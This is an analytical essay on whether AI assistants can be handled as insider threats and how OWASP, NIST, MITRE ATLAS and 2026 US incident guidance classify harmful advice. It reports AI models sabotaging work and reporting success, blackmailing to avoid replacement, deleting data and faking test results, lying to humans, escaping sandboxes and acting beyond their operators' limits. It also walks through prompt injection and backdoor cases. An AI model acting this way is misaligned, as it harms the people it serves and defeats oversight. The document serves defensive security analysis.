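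Testing partly makes up for the missing background. A tester can put a model through the same temptation 10,000 times, which no employer could do with a job applicant. But the model will also face far more temptations at work. If 5,000 employees each consult an assistant 20 times a day, and it gives seriously harmful advice once in 100,000 answers, the company gets about one such answer a day. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 runs without a single failure, and the runs would have to resemble real work closely enough for the result to apply there. A new version of the model would need new tests.

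Activity monitoring also works well on a model, in some ways better than on a person. Software can copy everything the model reads and writes, including any written reasoning, though Lynch and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not reflect what drove the behaviour. How well monitoring works depends on what it checks. In the sabotage simulation, the logs showed a completed run with no errors, but comparing the file the software loaded with the file the team had approved would have exposed the change at once.

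Behavioural baselines are less dependable. Insider programmes look for people who depart from their own habits or those of their peers, such as an accountant who starts downloading engineering drawings at night. An organisation may run thousands of copies of one model, and if they share a flaw, none will stand out from the others. A supplier's update can also change every copy overnight, making the old baseline useless even when nothing has gone wrong. Martin and Mercer propose using models from different suppliers to check one another, much as colleagues notice odd behaviour. That should help if the models have different flaws, but they may share flaws if their developers trained them on similar data.

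Deterrence hardly transfers to AI models. Under the 2012 standards, cleared employees must sign a statement acknowledging that the government monitors their network activity and could use it against them in criminal proceedings. A model has no career or liberty to lose. Martin and Mercer aim deterrence at outsiders who might try to manipulate a model, and those people can fear getting caught. In Anthropic's experiments, the prospect of replacement prompted blackmail. Dismissal is also a risky time with human employees, and CISA's updated guide has new advice on it. An organisation can avoid telling a model that it will be replaced, although an agent that reads the company's email may find out, as Alex did.

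An administrator can revoke an AI agent's credentials in minutes, without a disciplinary hearing, and replace it with another model the next day. But a newer version from the same supplier may have the same fault, and if the old model saved notes or instructions, the replacement may inherit them. Revoking access also does not retract advice that people have already received. In the West Midlands Police case, cutting off Copilot would not have removed the fictitious football match from the force's report to the safety advisory group.

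### Motive and accountability

One objection to the analogy is that a model has no motives. CISA describes intentional insiders as people seeking personal gain or acting on a grievance, and much of what insider programmes look for, such as debt or resentment, applies only to people. Martin and Mercer partly agree, arguing that language models lack the awareness that real deceit requires and that apparent scheming may result from statistical prediction applied to ambiguous instructions.

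This counts more against borrowing the warning signs than against borrowing the controls. In the sabotage simulation, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that it should "intervene subtly" because the team would restart a job that it openly cancelled. The model chose a method that was hard to notice, and a security team has to plan for concealment whether or not the model has a mind.

Accountability is a more serious problem. An employee who leaks secrets can lose a job or go to prison. Martin and Mercer say it is unclear whether an AI could be meaningfully accountable, and that there is no agreement on who should be accountable instead. Calling the model an insider could make this worse, because it encourages an organisation to blame a rogue model for its managers' decision to connect the model to the payroll system. An insider programme for models would therefore need to name a person accountable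 for each model's access.

### When the employee takes the last step

The insider-threat analogy fits best when the model does the damage itself. An agent that emails blueprints to a competitor or sabotages a training run uses its own authorised access, and revoking that access prevents it from doing so again. An assistant that persuades an administrator to open the file store relies on the administrator's access instead.

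The 2012 policy could be read to cover this, since it lists personnel among the resources an insider may have access to, and an approved assistant has access to staff. A human who talked a colleague into a harmful change would also count as an insider. But investigators could interview both colleagues, whereas a programme that monitors accounts would flag only the administrator. In simulations, Lynch and colleagues found models coaching people to disclose confidential information, so a model can cause a leak without sending anything to an outsider itself.

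The three measures Pistillo and colleagues recommend would need to change to cover advice. Testers would have to look for harmful recommendations as well as harmful actions. A monitor would have to judge whether a plausible paragraph about backup permissions was bad advice, which is much harder than spotting a forbidden file transfer. Controls on the model's permissions would not restrict the employee.

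Controls can restrict a model to recommending an action that it would otherwise take itself. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an assistant at an intelligence agency that holds notes from a top-secret briefing. Some lines have no classification marking. An analyst cleared only to the secret level asks for a summary, and the assistant could leak top-secret material by treating the unmarked lines as safe. The paper proposes removing the assistant's permission to add markings to the notes or summarise unmarked lines. The assistant may still suggest a marking for each line, with a level of confidence, for a human to confirm.

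This stops the assistant from leaking the material by itself, but it makes the human reviewer's judgement the last safeguard, with the weaknesses found in experiments on automation bias. If the reviewer accepts a wrong proposal because it looks confident, the top-secret line can reach the analyst in a later summary, and the record may show only that an authorised person approved the marking.

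## How do OWASP's lists for AI agents describe the risk?

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) uses the term Human-Agent Trust Exploitation for cases where a confident-sounding assistant leads a person to approve something harmful, such as a wrong classification marking. It is the ninth entry in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP's GenAI Security Project, an open community of security experts, published in December 2025.

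According to OWASP (2025), the list took more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology suppliers. A review board with members from organisations including NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute also evaluated it. Some contributors sell products that address the risks on the list, and a few of the endorsements in OWASP's announcement also serve as advertisements. The list is best read as informed expert opinion about which risks matter most.

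Organisations can choose whether to follow the list and whether to join OWASP's "adoption challenge", which offers recognition and certification. Other documents can give the list more force. OWASP's *Resources Library* includes a crosswalk that links 51 AI vulnerabilities, from four lists, to controls in established security frameworks, so a company that already has to meet one of those frameworks can see where each risk might fit.

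The codes in the list stand for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative:

- ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack: an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do.
- ASI02, Tool Misuse: the agent uses legitimate tools in destructive ways.
- ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse: the agent operates beyond its intended access.
- ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: someone poisons a component that the agent relies on.
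- ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution: ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code.
- ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning: planted information alters later behaviour.
- ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: forged messages misdirect agents.
- ASI08, Cascading Failures: a false signal spreads through automated systems.
- ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: a persuasive agent leads a human to approve something harmful.
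- ASI10, Rogue Agents: the agent departs from its intended behaviour.

OWASP also introduces a principle of "least agency", which the security company Aikido explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. The principle is sensible for an agent that can delete a database, but it does little about the influence of advice, because an assistant that only answers questions has hardly any autonomy to remove.

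### How an agent exploits trust

*Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM*, a paraphrase of ASI09 by the security-training company SecureFlag, explains that agents can sound confident, helpful and emotionally aware, so people come to trust them as they would a human expert. That trust can then be used to influence a decision, extract sensitive information or win approval for a risky action. The risk increases when users approve an action based on the agent's own explanation, without checking it independently.

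The entry also covers the missing evidence. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, a security vendor's summary, describes the agent as an "untraceable bad influence" that manipulates a human into performing "the final, audited action". The same gap in the evidence hides an assistant's role in a permission change. "Untraceable" is a little strong, since the conversation may survive even if nothing links it to the action.

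OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a longer threat list that accompanies the Top 10, gives an example of invoice fraud. An attacker hides instructions in material that a company's AI assistant reads, and the assistant replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. The employee trusts the answer and sends the money. In a second scenario, a compromised assistant tells a user to click a link for a security update, but the link leads to a phishing site.

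PointGuard AI lists several ways this kind of manipulation can work. An agent may give reasons too opaque for anyone to question, invent plausible reasons that hide what it is doing, or play on the user's emotions. Software without a confirmation step may let a single prompt trigger an irreversible transfer or deletion. Opening what looks like a read-only preview can also cause a change.

An agent's explanation can also mislead by omission. SC Media describes demonstrations in which coding assistants followed instructions hidden in a shared configuration file. The assistants added an external script to the files they generated and did not mention it in their replies, so a programmer who read only the reply would have approved the script without knowing it was there. SC Media reasonably treats this as a supply-chain attack, but the concealment also fits ASI09.

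OWASP gives less evidence for ASI09 than for much of the rest of the list. In its launch post, OWASP says that the risks are not theoretical and cites a named incident or demonstration for six of the ten entries, but not for ASI09. Such cases may be rare, or they may be hard to collect because the records leave the agent out.

### Does ASI09 require an attacker?

Much of the bad advice that employees receive involves no attacker. Amazon's engineer followed advice drawn from an outdated wiki page, and the public accounts of the Meta incident give no sign that anyone had tampered with the agent. If ASI09 covered only attacks, it would not cover either case.

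Descriptions of the entry differ on who or what exploits users' trust. The *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, mentions only attackers, who "exploit user overtrust in agent outputs". SecureFlag's description also includes unsafe designs: "Attackers or unsafe designs can exploit that trust". OWASP's launch post says "confident, polished explanations" misled people but does not say who or what caused them.

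If SecureFlag has paraphrased the entry faithfully, the words "or unsafe designs" mean that ASI09 does not require an attacker. A company could create the risk itself by deploying an assistant that states guesses as confidently as checked facts. It is less clear whether the entry covers a model that misleads people to pursue its own goal. Such a model could be called an unsafe design, but that stretches the phrase, and ASI10 describes the case better.

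An ordinary mistake is also a borderline case. A wrong answer doesn't exploit anything by itself, so it fits ASI09 only if the security team treats the way the tool presented it as the flaw. *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, by the developer Will Velida, takes this wider view. Velida's side project, Biotrackr, answers questions about personal health data, and Velida considers unintentional over-trust a bigger risk than attack for tools of this kind. In one hypothetical case, the agent tells the user that sleep quality improved by 23% in a month. The agent might have hallucinated the figure or filled a gap after one of its data requests failed. Either way, the user may skip a doctor's appointment because of it.

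A team that adopts the attacker-only reading will probably look for injected instructions and suspicious links. Neither would have helped Amazon's engineer.

### Rogue agents

ASI10 concerns an agent that stops behaving as intended. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* describes its subject as "the loss of behavioral integrity once divergence begins". Other entries cover what can cause the divergence, such as prompt injection or a tampered component. An agent is rogue because of how it acts afterwards, such as appearing to comply while pursuing a hidden goal, or taking over a trusted workflow.

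Suppose an attacker plants a note in a procurement assistant's memory, and for the next month the assistant steers staff towards one supplier. Planting the note falls under ASI06, and the steering arguably falls under ASI10. Separating them is useful because a security team can respond to the behaviour before it knows the cause, withdrawing the assistant the day someone notices the pattern and looking for the note later. The team still has to find the note, since a replacement assistant may inherit it.

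ASI10 includes cases without an attacker. OWASP's launch post describes agents showing "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and gives an incident at Replit, a coding platform, as its example. According to OWASP's longer threat list, Replit's coding agent hallucinated a database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. The list attributes the incident partly to poor separation between test and live systems.

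The longer list puts the Replit incident under supply-chain attacks, although its account mentions no compromised supplier. The Top 10 puts it in a different category. OWASP updated the longer list to match the Top 10, so age alone doesn't explain the difference. If OWASP itself classifies a well-known incident in two different ways, companies that count their incidents by category are likely to get inconsistent figures.

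Palo Alto Networks' guide describes rogue agents (ASI10) as "autonomous insider threats", which makes the entry similar to the proposals to treat models as insiders. It also shares their main limitation, because it mostly describes actions that agents take, such as colluding or hijacking workflows, and an assistant that gives one employee bad advice may do none of these. PointGuard AI includes the spread of misinformation among the consequences of ASI10, so persistent bad advice could qualify, but a single bad answer would be hard to recognise as a departure from intended behaviour.

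The guidelines for rogue agents focus on detecting the behaviour, containing it and recovering from it. The corresponding entry in OWASP's longer threat list recommends policy limits on autonomy, continuous monitoring of behaviour, controlled hosting, and regular red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. According to the entry, no cryptographic method yet exists for attesting to a language model's integrity, so organisations have to infer it from the model's inputs and outputs.

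For agents that deceive without an attacker's help, OWASP adds human confirmation of high-risk actions, separate models that check truthfulness, and "behavioral consistency analysis". A team could apply consistency analysis to advice by asking an assistant the same question in several ways and comparing the answers. This might expose an assistant that favours a supplier only when the finance chief asks, but it would miss one that gives everybody the same bad recommendation.

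### Where the ideas came from

OWASP began publishing its agentic guidance in February 2025, and the longer threat list came first. Version 1.1 of that list, from December 2025, contains 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17. It lists several of the ideas in ASI09 and ASI10 separately.

T15, Human Manipulation, includes the idea that trust makes people less sceptical. Its definition depends on an attacker: "attackers can coerce agents to manipulate users". But the same document's threat model overview describes agents themselves exploiting the trust people develop, especially in assistants that work alongside them. The uncertainty about whether ASI09 needs an attacker was therefore already present in the earlier list.

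T8, Repudiation and Untraceability, covers actions that nobody can trace because of poor logging or opaque decisions. In one scenario, an attacker manipulates the records of an AI-driven financial system so that unauthorised transactions are missing or incompletely recorded. OWASP recommends comprehensive, cryptographically signed logs that nobody can alter. T8 concerns actions by agents, but ASI09 goes further and notes that even a good record of a human's action can hide the agent's influence.

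T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors, is OWASP's clearest statement that an agent can cause harm by itself. OWASP says the threat arises "without direct malicious input" and distinguishes it from hallucination and random error. A few pages later, it says such behaviour occurs when attackers exploit prompt injection "or AI's tendency to bypass constraints". The two descriptions can be reconciled, but a reader who sees only the second might think first of attackers.

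The examples under T7 mostly involve agents acting directly, such as by trading on inside information. In one example that comes closer to harmful advice, an agent falsely claimed to have a vision impairment to persuade a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out of websites. But that person was an outsider whom the agent had hired, not an employee relying on a company's approved tool.

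The way the list groups these threats could cause a team to miss some of them. OWASP provides six questions to help teams find the threats relevant to their system. Deception (T7) and untraceability (T8) come under the first question, whether the agent independently determines the steps towards its goals. Manipulation (T15) comes under the fifth, whether the system requires human engagement. A team assessing a simple question-answering assistant could reasonably answer no to the first question and yes to the fifth. It would then consider manipulation but skip deception and untraceability, even though an assistant can give deceptive, untraceable advice without planning its own steps.

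T10, Overwhelming Human in the Loop, describes how attackers can flood reviewers with requests until they approve things in a hurry. OWASP recommends automating low-risk decisions and saving human attention for high-risk ones. This is in tension with ASI09's guidelines, which call for more confirmations. A company can follow both only if it can tell in advance which decisions are risky, but the permission change that exposed data at Meta may have looked routine.

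### Overreliance in OWASP's other guidance

For ordinary wrong answers, the agentic threat list refers readers to OWASP's separate Top 10 for applications built on language models, whose 2025 edition covers hallucination under an entry called Misinformation. The agentic list adds that an error can grow when an agent stores it in memory or passes it to other agents. In its example, an agent mistakes a suspicious transaction for a legitimate one, and other agents accept the mistake and act on it. The West Ham match spread through West Midlands Police in much the same way, except that people rather than agents passed it on.

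OWASP published a new edition of its language-model list in 2026, developed by hundreds of experts. It covers applications powered by language models in general, including plain chat assistants as well as agents. A team responsible for approved tools needs both this list and the agentic one, because the agentic list leaves general risks to other guidance by design.

The AI Exchange, OWASP's online guide to AI threats and controls, treats reliance on AI as a matter for management. Its *General controls* chapter attributes "underreliance, overreliance, and incorrect attribution of human tendencies" to people's unfamiliarity with AI. Including underreliance is helpful, given the evidence that people sometimes reject good advice more readily than they accept bad advice. The chapter also warns that models can become outdated and that errors are a normal part of machine learning. Its recommendations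 here are broad, including an inventory of AI uses, assigned responsibilities and training in AI literacy.

The same chapter advises organisations to treat a model's output as untrusted if the model or its training data is untrusted. An approved tool has usually passed some assessment, so staff could take this to mean that its output is safe to rely on. But a trusted model can still summarise an outdated page, as Amazon's case shows.

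### What a security team can build from ASI09

OWASP gives nine guidelines for ASI09. In a post, Velida quotes each one and compares it with Biotrackr. The post is a useful test of how much one competent developer can do with the guidelines.

| Guideline | What OWASP recommends | What Biotrackr has and lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmations | Human or multi-step approval before risky actions or access to extra-sensitive data | All 12 tools only read data; no confirmation before large retrievals |
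| Immutable logs | Tamper-proof records of user queries and agent actions | Keeps messages, times and tool names; administrators can change them |
| Behavioural detection | Monitoring for exposed data and risky actions over time | Collects the data; has no automatic alerts |
| Reporting | A plain-language risk summary not written by the model, and a way to flag suspicious behaviour | Has a fixed warning; lacks a flag button |
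| Adaptive trust calibration | Oversight that varies with risk, cues such as "low certainty", and staff training | Shows which tools it used; has no confidence scores |
| Content provenance | Sources, timestamps and integrity hashes on recommendations and external data | Names the tools; omits the details of each request |
| Separate preview from effect | No network calls or changes during a preview | Cannot change data; has no risk badge |
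| Interface safeguards | Visible differences for high-risk recommendations, and reminders of the agent's limits | Has a permanent banner; all answers look alike |
| Plan-divergence detection | Comparison of the agent's steps with approved workflows | Records the steps; has no baseline to compare them with |

Some of these measures, such as a flag button, a fixed warning and a read-only design, can be built with little interpretation. The instruction to keep the model from writing its own risk summary is particularly good, because a model that has given bad advice may also justify it. Velida also derives a simple check from the guidelines. If Biotrackr states specific health figures without having called any tool, it has almost certainly made them up.

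Other guidelines leave readers to work out the details. OWASP recommends alerts for unusual behaviour, but Velida had to choose what counts as unusual, and suggests flagging any session with more than 20 tool calls in an hour. That threshold suits one person's health data but would mean little in a bank. Comparing an agent's steps with an approved workflow can also miss bad advice, because an assistant that searches the company wiki, finds an outdated page and recommends the wrong change has followed its normal workflow exactly.

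Content provenance would have helped more in that case, because a source and date beside the recommendation might have shown how old the page was. An integrity hash, a digital fingerprint that shows whether a file has changed, would not have detected a problem because nobody had altered the page.

The guideline on logs has the most important omission. OWASP advises organisations to "Keep tamper-proof records of user queries and agent actions for audit and forensics." An answer in a chat window might count as an agent action, and a careful team would record it. But none of the nine guidelines explicitly covers recording what the employee did next. According to ASI09, the agent's role disappears because the human performs the final, audited action, yet its logging guideline does not cover linking that action to the agent's advice.

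In one of Velida's Biotrackr examples, the user asks whether to go on a diet. The agent reports a weight gain of 1.3 kg over 90 days, declines to recommend a diet and suggests seeing a professional. Biotrackr saves the reply and the name of the tool that fetched the data. If the user then starts a diet anyway, Biotrackr has no record of it. In a company, the equivalent action would usually appear in another system's log, under the employee's name.

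A team could match the assistant's answers to employees' actions by name and time, but this works badly for busy employees. Suppose an administrator makes 40 permission changes, spread evenly over an eight-hour day. If the team links each answer to every change the administrator makes in the next half hour, each answer will match two or three changes, whether or not it influenced any of them. Matching also fails when one person gets the advice and another acts on it, as happened at Meta.

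The team would therefore have to decide which answers count as consequential advice and how to pass an identifier for each one to the system where the employee acts. It would also need a way to record whether the employee followed, changed or ignored the advice. OWASP's later Agent Control Standard is meant to make agents traceable, but ASI09 on its own describes the missing evidence well and provides only part of a method for keeping it.

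## Which model behaviours do threat taxonomies leave out?

Security specialists wrote most threat taxonomies to describe attacks, so each entry assumes that somebody wants the system to fail. But an assistant can also give harmful advice because it read an outdated page, its training rewarded agreeable answers, or it is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. If a company's threat list has no entry for these cases, its security team is unlikely to test for them or keep evidence of them. OWASP's Human-Agent Trust Exploitation entry is broader than most, since it can cover an assistant that misleads people because of its design, with no attacker involved.

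### How an attack taxonomy works

The March 2025 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, is one of the most detailed classifications of attacks on AI. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage in the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker's goal may be to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output (an "integrity violation"), extract private information or, with generative AI, get round the safeguards against misuse. Capabilities are the things the attacker controls, such as the training data, the model's parameters or just the ability to send it questions. Knowledge ranges from everything about the system ("white-box") to little or nothing ("black-box").

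The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found are easy to classify this way. The attack happens after deployment. Its goal is an integrity violation, because the company behind the button wants recommendations in its own favour. The company controls some of the text that reaches the assistant and needs no inside knowledge of the model. A security team can use these details to look up the matching attack and the defences against it.

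The Amazon incident, in which an engineer followed advice drawn from an outdated wiki page, can't be classified in the same way. The failure happened after deployment, but there was no attacker whose goal, capability or knowledge could be classified. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that design and implementation flaws can cause failures such as inaccuracy without an adversary, but they explicitly exclude those flaws from their report's scope.

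The index of attacks on generative AI contains one apparent exception, "Misaligned Outputs", listed under integrity violations beside prompt injection and data poisoning. For predictive AI, the report defines an integrity violation as "deliberate interference" that makes a system serve an adversary's objective. If the same idea applies to generative AI, the entry covers outputs that an attacker caused and excludes those of a model that became misaligned during ordinary training.

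NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and adds a separate index for them, which should help companies whose agents read email or run commands. Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes the draft's structure in almost the same words as the 2025 edition, again in terms of attacker goals, capabilities and knowledge. That structure has no natural place for harm without an attacker.

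MITRE ATLAS, the knowledge base that Microsoft used to classify the buttons, is also organised around the attacker. Its "tactics" are an attacker's aims at successive stages, such as gaining access, staying in the system and causing harm. Its "techniques" are ways of achieving those aims, such as prompt injection and poisoning training data. ATLAS treats hallucination as something attackers exploit. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and attackers can learn which names the models invent and publish malicious packages under them. If nobody has exploited an invented name, no technique applies, even if a developer loses a day's work to the mistake.

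Both works set out to classify attacks, and defenders need to know what attackers do, so it would be unfair to call these omissions errors. But a company would be mistaken to treat a list of attacks as a list of everything that can go wrong with its AI tools.

In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, uses a broader classification. It divides AI incidents into intentional ones, such as backdoors and data poisoning, and unintentional ones, such as discrimination, "unauthorized decisions" and user error. Amazon's incident would fit the unintentional group, but a company might well file it under user error, the label Amazon chose, which would again leave out the tool's bad advice.

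### When the agent is the source of the incident

US agencies used to define AI incidents mainly as harm to AI systems. According to SecurityWeek, CISA focused a 2024 exercise on incidents that threatened the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enabled, or of information stored on them. In May 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) still associated the working definition with AI as a "victim or target". The presentation also listed AI as a deceiver, but one that served an attacker, as in more convincing phishing, or a defender, as in a decoy system.

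The events of summer 2026 were hard to describe in those terms because nobody had attacked the models involved. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). In October, NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). A September 2026 executive order requires US federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", and the term implies no particular level of capability.

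The agencies define an SI control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be implicit, but the operator must have imposed them to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation.

A test at Anthropic illustrates the definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

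There was therefore no break-in, but the model had crossed a boundary its operator had set. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, which originates with the SI system, from a cybersecurity incident, which happens to a computer system or the information on it. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's network without being directed to. A control incident can also fall outside computer security, as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine.

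An organisation should respond differently to a control incident than to an attack on a model. Restoring a clean copy and shutting out the attacker may solve the problem after an attack, but after a control incident the clean copy may behave the same way, because nobody tampered with the original.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The agencies say that actions resulting from a malicious prompt injection or an intentionally backdoored model are instructed, so they don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The agent is following someone's instructions, even though that person had no right to give them, so the investigation should look for the attacker and the route the instructions took. The word "primary" seems to leave room for mixed cases. If a planted note told an agent to favour one supplier, and the agent then deleted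 its own logs uninstructed, the deletion could still count.

*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists the ten voluntary practices by stage, in the usual order of incident response. An organisation prepares by (1) building technical controls, such as minimal access and restricted network connections, and (2) getting its staff ready, for instance through drills. It then (3) monitors for unexpected activity and (4) validates and secures the monitors. During an incident, it (5) collects, retains and analyses evidence, (6) shuts down the undesired activity, and (7) verifies and strengthens containment before the agent resumes work. It also (8) coordinates with affected parties, (9) notifies the government and (10) shares information publicly. On evidence, Hoefer reports that the agencies call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, root-cause analysis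 and after-action reports. Johnson adds that the agencies want executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart work and warn against relying solely on other AI systems as monitors.

The practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, though they "may also apply" to deployers. NSA (2026) urges all organisations that use SI to adopt them. A company investigating an approved tool could borrow the practice on evidence, but reconstructing what the agent did would cover events only up to the answer on the employee's screen, not the permission change or payment that followed.

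### Five causes of the same advice

Consider again the administrator who follows an assistant's advice to give a backup account access to the entire file store, and suppose that a narrower permission would have fixed the problem. The advice could have at least five causes:

- **Honest error.** The assistant relied on an outdated wiki page. Nothing in its training or instructions pushed it towards the wrong answer.
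- **Planted text.** An attacker hid an instruction in a support page that the assistant read.
- **Backdoored model.** An attacker tampered with the model's training so that it recommends broad access whenever a certain product name appears.
- **Advice shaped to please.** The administrator's question hinted at a preference for a quick fix, and the model had learned that agreeable answers earn higher scores.
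- **Deliberately misleading advice.** The model found the narrower fix and left it out, because broad access served a goal of its own.

The table classifies each cause under four schemes. An asterisk marks a classification that rests on interpretation because the scheme's wording doesn't settle it. ASI09 is OWASP's entry on exploited trust, and ASI10 is its entry on rogue agents.

| Cause | NIST attack taxonomy | MITRE ATLAS | SI control incident | OWASP |
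|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Out of scope | No technique* | No* | ASI09 only if the tool's presentation was at fault*; not ASI10* |
| Planted text | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection | Not as primary cause, because the action is instructed | ASI09*; ASI10 if the behaviour persists* |
| Backdoored model | Backdoor poisoning | Poisoned training data or an altered model | Not as primary cause, because the action is instructed | ASI09*; ASI10 if the behaviour persists* |
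| Advice shaped to please | Out of scope* | No technique* | No, unless it breaks one of the operator's controls* | ASI09 as an unsafe design*; ASI10 arguable* |
| Deliberately misleading advice | Out of scope* | No technique* | Arguable* | ASI10*; ASI09 also describes the method* |

NIST and ATLAS have clear places for the two causes that involve an attacker. The SI definition excludes exactly those two, and it covers the other three poorly or not at all because it was written for agents that exceed their instructions. Only OWASP's entries could cover all five, and each placement depends on interpretation. Two competent teams could easily disagree about the last two rows, and their incident counts would then differ even if their tools behaved identically.

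To use the table, a company also has to know the cause, which the audit record of the permission change won't show.

### Advice shaped by training

The fourth cause may produce a result that neither the user nor the developer wanted. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic test.

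The score only approximates what the developer wants. When a grader can't easily check an answer, one that looks right may score as well as one that is right, so training can reward persuasiveness along with accuracy. If graders prefer answers that agree with them, the model can learn to flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. A reward-seeking model goes further, having learned to work out what its grader wants and supply it even where the user or developer wants something else.

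In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering and agreeable, a behaviour known as sycophancy. The company said it had focused too much on short-term user feedback. The sycophancy was unintended, and no outsider had interfered.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured a related effect that matters more for advice. They trained models on human feedback using a standard method, then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and about 18 points on programming problems. The time limit probably increased the effect, but an administrator with a failing backup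 may also spend less than ten minutes checking an answer.

None of this counts as an attack under NIST's taxonomy, because the training worked the way its developers set it up. If an outsider had submitted thousands of false ratings to produce the same behaviour, it would count as data poisoning, even though the model and its advice could be identical.

A company can test for sycophancy without access to the model's training. It can ask the assistant the backup question in neutral terms, then ask again with the same facts and a hint that the administrator would like to grant full access. If the recommendation changes, and the difference persists over many repetitions, the hint is the likely reason. Reward-seeking is harder to detect from outside, since the answer an employee hints at is often the one a grader would prefer.

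### When the employee asked for the advice

Deliberately misleading advice is the most troubling behaviour in the table. Models have deceived the people they worked for in simulations, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged a training run and reported success. No one had instructed it to do so, and the sabotage would fit the SI definition well. Misleading advice is harder to classify because the employee asked for a recommendation, the assistant gave one, and the employee then took the harmful action.

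Text can be an action. NIST, NSA and CISA include unauthorised communications with external parties in their examples of control incidents. Hoefer mentions another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department in July 2026, which Anthropic did not detect until late September. The tip was only text, but the police had not asked for it, whereas the administrator had asked the assistant about the backup.

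A reasonable counterargument is that the administrator asked for a good recommendation and did not instruct the model to deceive. NSA describes control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent", and misleading advice fits that description fairly well if impacts through a human's actions count.

The formal definition still requires the agent to have compromised a policy, control or security measure, which depends partly on what the operator has written down. The agencies advise giving agents instructions that state the scope of the task and any restrictions. If the company had told its assistant always to recommend the narrowest access that works, hiding a narrower fix would break an explicit policy, and the case for calling it a control incident would be much stronger. Somebody would still have to decide whether one paragraph of bad advice was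 "significant". An assistant that can only answer questions may also fall outside the definition, since the agencies define SI agents as systems that execute actions autonomously.

Advice about the assistant's own oversight comes closest to the definition. An assistant might recommend that the administrator switch off its activity logging, giving the plausible reason that logging slows the server. If the administrator agrees, the company loses a control meant to ensure human oversight, even though the assistant has changed nothing itself. The agencies also define a control near-miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. A company could sensibly record the recommendation as a near-miss even if the administrator refused it.

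Whether the incident at Meta counts as a control incident may depend on who posted the wrong answer, which made little difference to the harm. If Meta had even an implicit policy that its agent needed approval to post, the agent's unapproved answer was arguably a control incident. If the engineer had passed on the same answer by hand, the agent would have done nothing uninstructed.

The harm itself still has a category. The definition of a cybersecurity incident that NIST uses covers events that jeopardise the confidentiality of information without lawful authority, as well as violations of security policy. The exposure at Meta fits easily. A security team would open a case, contain the damage and report it. But when recording the cause, the team would have a standard term for a phishing email that led to the change and none for an assistant's advice.

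NIST may yet fill this gap. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and academia. The report covers attacks on SI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", a phrase broad enough to include bad advice. Areas for future work include updating NIST's incident-response guide, collecting evidence, and dividing responsibilities between developers, deployers and users.

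### Is bad advice a quality problem?

A security manager could reply that most of this is someone else's responsibility. Companies already test products for wrong answers before buying them, sample their output, correct the source documents and complain to the supplier. Human colleagues also give wrong answers, and threat taxonomies don't list those as threats.

This reply is mostly right about honest errors. Amazon's outdated wiki page, for example, was more a job for an editor than for an incident-response team. If 5,000 employees each ask an assistant 20 questions a day and 1% of the answers are wrong, treating each wrong answer as a security incident would create 1,000 cases a day and leave analysts little time to deal with attacks.

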